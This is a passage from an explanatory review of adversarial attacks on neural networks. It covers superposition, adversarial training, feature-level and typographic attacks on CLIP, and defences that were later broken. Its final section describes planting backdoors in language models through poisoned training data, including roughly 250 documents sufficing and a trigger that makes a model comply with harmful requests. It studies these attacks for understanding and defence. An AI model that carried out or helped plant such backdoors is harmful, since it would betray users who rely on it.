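They first searched for attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The cosine similarity between the attacks it found and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in thirty dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of about 0.

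This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula gives the steepest way to change the score difference in any network of this form, including one whose class directions are at right angles. PGD searches for the steepest way to increase the error. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest setting.

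Stevinson and colleagues ran more informative experiments in which they varied the amount of superposition. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The next table gives the share of inputs that networks still classified correctly under attack as the classes became more crowded.

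| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could by itself lower accuracy under attack. But in the table, accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions, so crowding matters much more here than the number of classes.

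In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

#### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one network often fools another trained separately, so attackers can succeed without access to the target's weights. Superposition offers an explanation. The best attack depends only on the overlaps between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change the overlaps. Two networks with different weights therefore have the same best attacks if their feature directions differ only by a rotation.

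If the arrangements differ, the attack can have the opposite effect. Suppose a second pentagon network has classes 2 and 4 swapped. It gives (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) the same scores for classes 0 and 1 as the first network, but adding 0.2 of evidence for class 2 widens class 0's lead over class 1 from 0.14 to 0.36.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which pieces of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. Networks learn to give features that are often active together directions that interfere less, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. They compared 45 pairs of networks under each of three conditions:

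- When the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangements varied widely, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the evidence came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred.
- When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to occur together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

An image classifier has many layers between the pixels and the class scores, and nobody knows all the features it uses. Stevinson and colleagues therefore studied only the class directions in the last layer, which they could read from the weights. They trained vision transformers (image classifiers built on the transformer design) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores.

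Each attack was designed to make the network mistake one class for another, and could change each pixel by at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The researchers calculated how strongly each attack pushed the image towards each of the other eight classes, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car to the network also suppressed "horse" and promoted "ship".

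| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the layer widens and the class directions overlap less. A convolutional network and a third design showed the same trend. Some of the correlation in narrow layers is unavoidable, because a network that computes ten scores from two numbers can't change one score without changing most of the others.

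The last column is a serious problem for superposition as a general explanation. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions overlapped little, yet the attack still left the network with only 15% of its clean accuracy, compared with 20% for the narrowest network. Interference between classes therefore seems to determine what form an attack takes in these networks, but not whether it works. Features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other, which this experiment didn't measure.

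Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to show that vulnerability to attacks is not just the result of a narrow layer limiting the network's general capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in line with accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under attack hardly changed.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also leads networks to use fewer of their dimensions, even without an artificial bottleneck. In a vision transformer with 384 dimensions in its hidden layers, increasing the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number needed to capture 95% of the variation from 29 to 6. The correlation with the predicted attack pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that weight decay may inadvertently create adversarial weaknesses. As with the bottleneck, though, a closer match to the predicted pattern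 doesn't mean that attacks succeed more often.

Separately trained classifiers tended to arrange their classes in similar ways, such as placing "cat" closer to "dog". This could help explain why attacks transfer between real image classifiers. But when the researchers started from a network pretrained on millions of other photographs, its accuracy came close to 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. The shared arrangement may therefore reflect which classes the less accurate networks often confused. If so, it can't explain transfer between very accurate classifiers, at least not at the last layer.

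### What adversarial training does to features

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels. If superposition causes the vulnerability, a network made robust this way should have less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability and whether the reverse is also true. They used networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by making the features more or less sparse. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because opposite features interfere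 negatively and a ReLU removes negative values.

Gorton and Lewis then trained the same networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The networks became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined closely, the average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were also harder to fool than expected from their remaining superposition, so robustness depends on more than the number of features per dimension.

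Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which complicates the first experiment. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer ways to attack it. The adversarial training experiment avoids some of this difficulty because it changes superposition while holding sparsity fixed.

#### ResNet18 and a disputed measurement

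No one can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. They reasoned that an autoencoder limited to a few active features per input will reconstruct activation vectors less accurately if the network packs in more features. They compared ResNet18 models adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths and found that more robust models had lower reconstruction error.

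They could think of no other reason for the smaller error. But the robust networks' activation vectors may vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if no features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also consider the link between this error and interference uncertain, because nobody has tested for such alternatives.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active in ResNet18. In the last stage of the network, clean images averaged 126 active features and images attacked with PGD averaged 351. This increase is expected if attacks work by switching on many features that interfere with the target. But a simpler one-step attack averaged only 128 in the same stage.

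Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and combined the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four features have equal shares of the activity, $F$ is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Superposition is measured by dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer. In small networks whose features were known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with one taken directly from the weights.

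Adversarial training did not always reduce the number of effective features. In networks that classified only two types of handwritten digits or clothing, the number as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late ones gained up to four times as many.

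Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when the network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't. This might reconcile the two ResNet results, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the measures could also disagree for technical reasons. $F$ reflects how evenly activity is spread over a dictionary, but not how much the directions overlap, so a network could add features and still reduce the interference that matters for attacks. Bereska and colleagues do not settle whether superposition and robustness are causally linked.

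#### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers a reason for the reduction in superposition Gorton and Lewis found. Adversarial training may lead a network to drop the features that an attacker can easily corrupt, leaving fewer to fit into the same number of dimensions.

Elimadi used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, with the strong ones 30 times as large. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none, so the networks could represent all 100.

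The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. An attack could be a tenth as long as the average input, and that length comes mostly from strong features. This made an attack at least about five times as large as an active weak feature, so it could always overwhelm one. The networks also only had to reproduce their inputs, not classify them. Elimadi acknowledges that weak features only approximate the fragile features in real images, and proposes testing the idea on real networks.

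### Fragile patterns in the data

Elimadi's distinction comes from an older explanation, that the weakness originates in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

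They define a feature as a function $f(x)$ of the input and write the label $y$ as 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose two features each have an average agreement of 0.8 with the label. If an attacker can lower the first feature's agreement by at most 0.3, it stays at 0.5 or above, so the feature is robust. If an attacker can lower the second's by 2, it falls to −1.2, and the feature points to the wrong label.

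Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such fragile features help with classification. They chose a new class for each of CIFAR-10's training images, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, almost every image in the resulting dataset has the wrong label. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

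With new classes chosen at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, all images of one class received the same new label, so the content a person would recognize consistently matched the wrong class. The network still scored 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

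This account also explains why attacks transfer. Networks that learn from similar data rely on similar fragile patterns, so reversing a pattern fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

#### Can superposition explain the relabelling experiment?

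The experiment seems to conflict with superposition. If an attack works by adding evidence for unrelated classes, a network trained on attacked images should learn the wrong associations. Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

The pentagon shows how this could work when the new labels are random. The attack from class 0 to class 1 mostly changes the evidence for classes 2 and 4. But images with the new label 1 come from all the other classes, and the average of the four attacks towards class 1 is

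$$(0.39,\; 1.25,\; 0.39,\; -1.01,\; -1.01)$$

The largest change is now an increase in the evidence for class 1. The unrelated changes partly cancel out, and a network trained on these inputs could learn the right association. The relabelling experiment therefore shows that attacks contain useful patterns, but it doesn't rule out interference as the reason the attacks work.

The two accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about wider layers. If fragile patterns in the data cause the weakness, any network trained only for accuracy will rely on them, however many dimensions it has. If interference between features is the cause, adding dimensions should make the network more robust. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the answer. Adding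 dimensions eliminated attacks in their synthetic task but made almost no difference in their vision transformers.

Both causes may be at work. Elimadi's networks suggest that fragile features might add to the crowding, so that dropping them reduces both problems. Not all attacks depend on useful patterns, however. Ilyas and colleagues mention a way to construct adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about real images.

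### Narrow and wide networks

In 2022, researchers compared deep networks with narrow layers to shallow networks with wide layers, matched for accuracy and number of weights, and found that the deep networks were harder to fool. Critics raise this as another objection to the idea that superposition causes adversarial weaknesses, because if superposition is worse in narrow layers, the deep networks should have been easier to fool.

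One reply is that superposition depends on the number of features per dimension, not on width alone. A deep network can spread its features over many layers, so each narrow layer may hold fewer of them. But any information the final answer depends on must pass through every layer, and a narrow layer has fewer dimensions to carry it. Depth may also affect robustness for reasons unrelated to superposition. The comparison is evidence against a simple rule that narrower means weaker, but it can't settle the question without a count of the features in each layer.

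Network size raises a similar difficulty, because larger networks tend to be only slightly more robust than smaller ones despite having many more dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that larger networks also represent many more features, so their features would still have to share dimensions. That is plausible for language models, since there are always more rare facts to store. But it also makes the explanation hard to refute, because one can always suppose that a vulnerable wide network has more features. Testing the idea would require changing superposition in a real network while holding everything else fixed, which Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do.

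Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is *sufficient* for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their synthetic task is good evidence that it is sufficient, but can't show whether it is necessary, because the task contained no fragile patterns or other weaknesses that could have remained once the class directions were at right angles. In a real classifier, an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. Stevinson and colleagues expect that weakness to be superposition mainly in networks that are short of dimensions.

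## Attacks that work by setting an internal feature

An attacker usually searches for a change to the input that makes a network give a wrong answer, regardless of what happens in its hidden layers. An attacker can also choose a hidden state and search for a small change to the input that produces it. The later layers receive only that hidden state, so they respond as if the network were processing a different input.

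An attacker can set an internal feature in some models without any calculation. If a model has learned to recognise written words, a handwritten label may be enough to switch on the feature the attacker wants.

### Matching another image's hidden state

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced the calculated version in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, first released in 2015. They took two photographs, a source and a guide, and looked for an image $x$ that stays close to the source but has almost the same activation vector as the guide:

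$$\min_x\; \lVert h_k(x) - h_k(x_g)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_s\rVert_\infty < \delta$$

Here $x_s$ is the source, $x_g$ is the guide and $h_k$ gives the activation vector of layer $k$. The limit $\delta$ applies to each pixel value separately. Sabour and colleagues usually set it to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that people find hard to notice. The search doesn't use the labels of the two images.

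Suppose a photograph of a car produces the vector (1, 8) and one of a dog produces (9, 2). The distance between them is 10. If altering the car photograph changes its vector to (8.4, 2.8), the distance falls to 1, or 10% of the original.

In Caffenet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the last hidden layer before the class scores has 4,096 numbers. At this layer, the attack reduced the distance to 12% of the original on average. In a test of 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Several other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The attack was less effective on early layers: at Caffenet's second convolutional layer, with the same pixel limit, it reduced the distance only to 66% of the original.

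The new hidden states also look natural. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples, made only to get a wrong label, tended to produce more unusual hidden states. Defences that look for unusual activation vectors may therefore miss images altered to match a guide.

Such small changes work partly because a network adds up many pixels. Suppose a hidden unit sums 10,000 pixel values, half of them with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01. On an ordinary photograph, the contributions largely cancel. If an attacker adds 10 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 10 from the rest, the sum rises by 1,000.

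But this can't be the whole explanation. Sabour and colleagues ran the same search on a linear approximation of the network around the source image, where effects can only add up in this way. The resulting images stayed at least about 80% of the original distance from the guide. On the real network, with a generous pixel limit, the attack cut the distance to 50% of the original even at the second convolutional layer.

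The attack also worked on untrained networks. With one kind of random weights, it reduced the distance at the last hidden layer to 12%, the same as in the trained network. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in training data can't explain this, because an untrained network has learned no patterns. However, an untrained network gives no meaningful answers, so the result shows only that hidden states are easy to move. Training may still contribute to classification errors.

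*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) made these attacks faster by replacing the slow search with simple gradient steps, and applied them to face recognition systems that compare hidden states. Such a system stores an average vector for each person and accepts a new photograph if its vector is close enough. Using photographs of twelve celebrities, the attack could impersonate all of the more than 2,600 people in the collection. Against the complete classifier, which chooses one person from the whole list, it succeeded about 98% of the time and needed slightly more visible changes. The comparison systems may be easier to fool partly because the attacker only has to come within a fixed distance of the target and doesn't have to make the target score higher than everyone else.

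*LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, trained extra classifiers on a network's hidden layers and used their errors to guide an attack on the network's final answer. This guidance made the attack more effective against networks designed to resist attacks.

### Which layers carry the weakness

When an attack targets only the final answer, it is less clear which layers are responsible for its success, but probe results suggest the last ones. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear probe on every layer of a ResNet152 to classify small CIFAR-10 photographs. They then altered photographs to make the network's final answer wrong, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Most of the probes still gave the original class, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only in the very last layers.

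They also attacked individual layers. The accuracy of the attacked layer's probe fell to zero, but layers far from it, earlier or later, were mostly unaffected. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports the same pattern in the same type of network on the same photographs, so it adds little independent evidence.

Preliminary experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results. When small pixel changes made a classifier built on CLIP mistake a lemon for a tomato, a probe for "sphere" responded to the change in the last layer, but not in the first or a middle layer.

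#### A defence built on the middle layers

If the middle layers still encode the right class, a network could use them to resist the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that combines predictions from many layers. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class, which prevents an error in a single layer from determining the answer. The defence also gives the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. Without adversarial training, the best version correctly classified 72% of attacked CIFAR-10 images in a standard set of tests.

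Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of this robustness disappeared under an attack designed specifically for the defence. They trained the defence with its official code and measured 62% accuracy in the standard tests, but only 11% under this attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

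The standard attacks had failed because the defence gave them misleading gradients. Its random noise changed the gradient from one run to the next, and its rule for combining scores made small improvements hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, averaged the gradients over many random runs, and then used the resulting images against the original defence. (An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed changes larger than the limit. These are the corrected figures.)

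The middle layers had seemed robust because the earlier attacks did not need to disturb them. Once the model's answer depended on those layers, an attacker could manipulate them too.

#### Repairs work better in early layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which layers make a network vulnerable. They reset some of the layers in ordinary image classifiers and retrained only those on attacked images, leaving the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers made the networks much more robust, but retraining only the late layers did not. In the reverse experiment, they retrained the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images. The network lost its robustness, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

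No single layer produced the benefits. In a ResNet-18, they built up over the first seven layers and then levelled off. On the larger images of ImageNet, the middle layers mattered as well. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow also concluded, in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, that every layer contributes but earlier ones matter more.

These findings are consistent with the probe results, because a disturbance can begin in an early layer and become detectable only in a later one. Suppose an attack shifts an image by 0.1 towards the wrong class, each of five layers doubles the shift, and a probe gives the wrong class once the shift exceeds 1. The shifts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, so only the last two probes are wrong. If retraining stops the first two layers from doubling the shift, the shift reaches only 0.8 in the last layer and the attack fails.

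Siddiqui and Breuel found that stopping the growth in the last two layers doesn't work as well in real networks, although it would in this example. One likely reason is that they designed new attacks for each repaired network. If the late layers become harder to fool, an attack can disturb the early layers more strongly, much as attacks did against the defence that relied on middle layers.

Probes show where a particular attack changes the class that a linear classifier can read, while retraining shows which layers have to change for the network to withstand new attacks. A probe for the class can miss other changes to the same hidden state. Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked and clean images produced different distributions of activation vectors after the first block of a ResNet-50, and almost completely separate ones after the fourth. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the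 vectors, which can exaggerate separation, though three mapping methods gave similar results.

Studies disagree on whether attacks on early or middle layers disrupt later ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that they did not disrupt the late layers. But when Yu and colleagues attacked the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinary network, the disturbance grew in later layers and changed the final answer. Attacking an early block also often led to wrong answers in seven networks trained to resist attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network was much deeper and had been pretrained on ImageNet, so how far a disturbance travels may depend on the network.

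### Written words in CLIP

An attack is easier to trace through the hidden layers when the feature it uses has a clear meaning. The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained on pictures from the web and their captions. Training moves each picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the photograph's.

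Words in a picture often help CLIP match it to its caption. For example, the caption may well repeat the title on a book cover or the name on a shop sign. Training therefore rewards CLIP for reading, as it does for using any other cue that predicts the right answer.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP contains "multimodal neurons", units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They also found that a paper label reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Such typographic attacks require no access to the model. A person would see the label but still recognise the apple.

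Suppose CLIP's image vector has one entry for "cat" and one for "goose". The cat's appearance contributes (3, 0). If someone writes "goose" on the photograph and the word contributes (0, 4), the total is (3, 4) and CLIP labels the photograph "goose". The evidence for a cat is still in the vector, so removing the word's contribution would restore the right answer.

### Finding and switching off the parts that read

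In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in five versions of CLIP. The image network in each is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and computes a vector for each one. An extra vector, the class token, collects information about the whole picture and becomes the picture's final representation. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between these vectors. A head's attention weights determine how much the class token takes from each patch and how much from itself.

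Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers where information about written words reaches the class token. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. In every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe performed poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% by the end. Most of that improvement came from the attention heads. The MLP, a small network that is the other main component of each layer, tended to make both probes less accurate.

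They next looked for the heads responsible. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text:

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{t} A_t}$$

Here $A_t$ is the class token's attention weight on patch $t$, and a head's score combines this share over all the photographs. If a head gives weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 to four patches, and only the last contains text, the share is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The remaining 0.4 is on the class token itself and doesn't count. In the smallest model, the few heads with unusually high scores were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved sharply only after them.

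A head that attends to text does not necessarily affect the answer, so as a last step Hufe and colleagues switched heads off in order of their scores, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They left a head off if this improved accuracy on the photographs with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row failed to help.

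The next table compares this repair with a simpler one, in which a separate program finds and blurs the text in a picture. The last two columns show how accurately the models recognise words in photographs when choosing from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | Misleading word, original model | Misleading word, heads off | Misleading word, text blurred | Word reading, original model | Word reading, heads off |
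|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1 point. It also raised accuracy on food photographs with misleading words by 20 to 29 points, although no food photographs were used to choose the heads.

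A further experiment supports the view that the attack works through these heads. Hufe and colleagues left the heads on but shifted their attention from the patches to the class token. The more they shifted it, the less likely the model was to choose the written word. Shifting attention toward the patches made the attack more effective.

With the heads off, a misleading word still lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points compared with ordinary photographs. The models could also still read some words, so other parts of the network must carry written information too. On one set of 180 photographs of real sticky notes, an older method that learns an extra piece of text to add to the captions reached 82.8% with ViT-L, compared with 60.6% for Dyslexify. Dyslexify did better on two other such sets.

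Typographic attacks could be dangerous in medicine. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. On one melanoma test, misleading text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the reading heads raised it to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence. They argue that such attacks aren't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to choose a written word. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. They also warn that someone might design text to attract more attention from the reading heads. The defence built on middle layers collapsed, which is a reason to run such tests before relying on this one.

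### Finding the reading heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled photographs to decide which heads to switch off. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds these heads without labelled photographs. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an attention layer's output from a few features in a learned dictionary. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to a single head.

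Two scores then separate the features for words from those for objects. The clarity score measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other. If the CLIP vectors of these $N$ images are $e_1, \dots, e_N$, the score is their average cosine similarity:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

If three images of Siamese cats have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the clarity score is 0.8. Three images that share only similar lettering might have similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.2. In one example from the paper, a feature responded to pictures that had little in common except that they contained words such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

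A low clarity score could also mean that a feature has no consistent meaning. The text attribution score helps to rule this out. Liu and colleagues add text to unlabelled images at a known position, then calculate how much the feature would strengthen if the head attended more to the text patches, and how much if it attended more to the other patches. The score is the first value divided by the sum of both, so values of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

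The method averages the scores over each head's features, selects the heads with the most extreme averages and shifts those heads' attention from the patches to the class token. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of typographic attacks, accuracy improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 1%. The largest gain is the best of many combinations, so it is not typical.

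In 2025, Sonia Joseph and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to steer CLIP's image network and defend it against typographic attacks. Their method works on features of a whole layer, and Liu and colleagues point out that it does not identify which attention heads are responsible for reading text.

### Why removing the feature has a cost

Written words are often the best evidence in a picture. In a photograph of a plain white bottle, the label may be the only thing that distinguishes medicine from bleach. If a model ignores the word "bleach" so that false labels can't mislead it, it will also miss the word on a bottle that does contain bleach.

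In the reading tests in the table, the repair lowered word recognition by 12 to 31 points, with the largest losses in the two smallest models. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed because most of them can be classified without reading. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their altered models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of being able to read.

Blurring the text has the same drawback, although it protected all five models better. It also requires running a text detector on every image, whereas switching off the heads is a single change to the model. However, switching off the heads protects only the class token. Systems that answer questions about pictures often also use the patch vectors, which may still contain the word.

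Liu and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy by suppressing a reading head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually large compared with its normal contribution on images without text. This version has almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary images. But a large contribution indicates only that the image probably contains text, not that the text is misleading, so an accurate label on a bottle can trigger the same suppression as an attacker's note.

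## How training data plants triggers and hidden traits

Typographic attacks exploit a feature that CLIP learned from ordinary captions, but someone who can alter the training data can plant a feature of their own. The classic demonstration is *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They added small patterns, such as a yellow square, to some training images of traffic signs and mislabeled those images. The network still classified ordinary signs well, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign.

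Training data can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. Language models have given malicious answers after training on faulty code, and have named owls as their favourite animal after training on lists of numbers.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A training example changes a feature's weight only if it contains the feature, so clean images don't affect the weight of a yellow square. Every altered image pushes that weight in the same direction, until the network gives the attacker's label. The square becomes a shortcut because it predicts the label whenever it appears in the training data, where the attacker deliberately put it.

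Suppose a network scores a stop sign 8 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", but training has taught it to add 10 to the "speed limit" score when it detects the square. A stop sign with the square then scores 11 for "speed limit", and the network misreads it. Without the square, the scores are still 8 and 1, as in a network with no backdoor, so a test on a million clean images would not reveal the backdoor. Testers would have to include the trigger, and they don't know what it is. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

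The same reasoning suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If training goes through the data once and features don't share weights, extra clean examples don't cancel any of the updates from the poisoned ones. Features in real networks do share weights, though, so clean examples can still weaken the link between trigger and behaviour.

### Counting poisoned documents

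In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

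The researchers measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that attackers would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which here would be 260 million tokens.

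The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other experiments. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

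These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a commercial model. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. The backdoor in Pythia slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines that question.

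### Where the trigger lives in the GAPERON models

A backdoor could use dedicated parts of a network or parts that already serve another function. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, using GAPERON, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, according to *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of the same models.

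Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages that were newer than the models' training data and split each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. They used another model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each real trigger, they made ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens from other Latin words.

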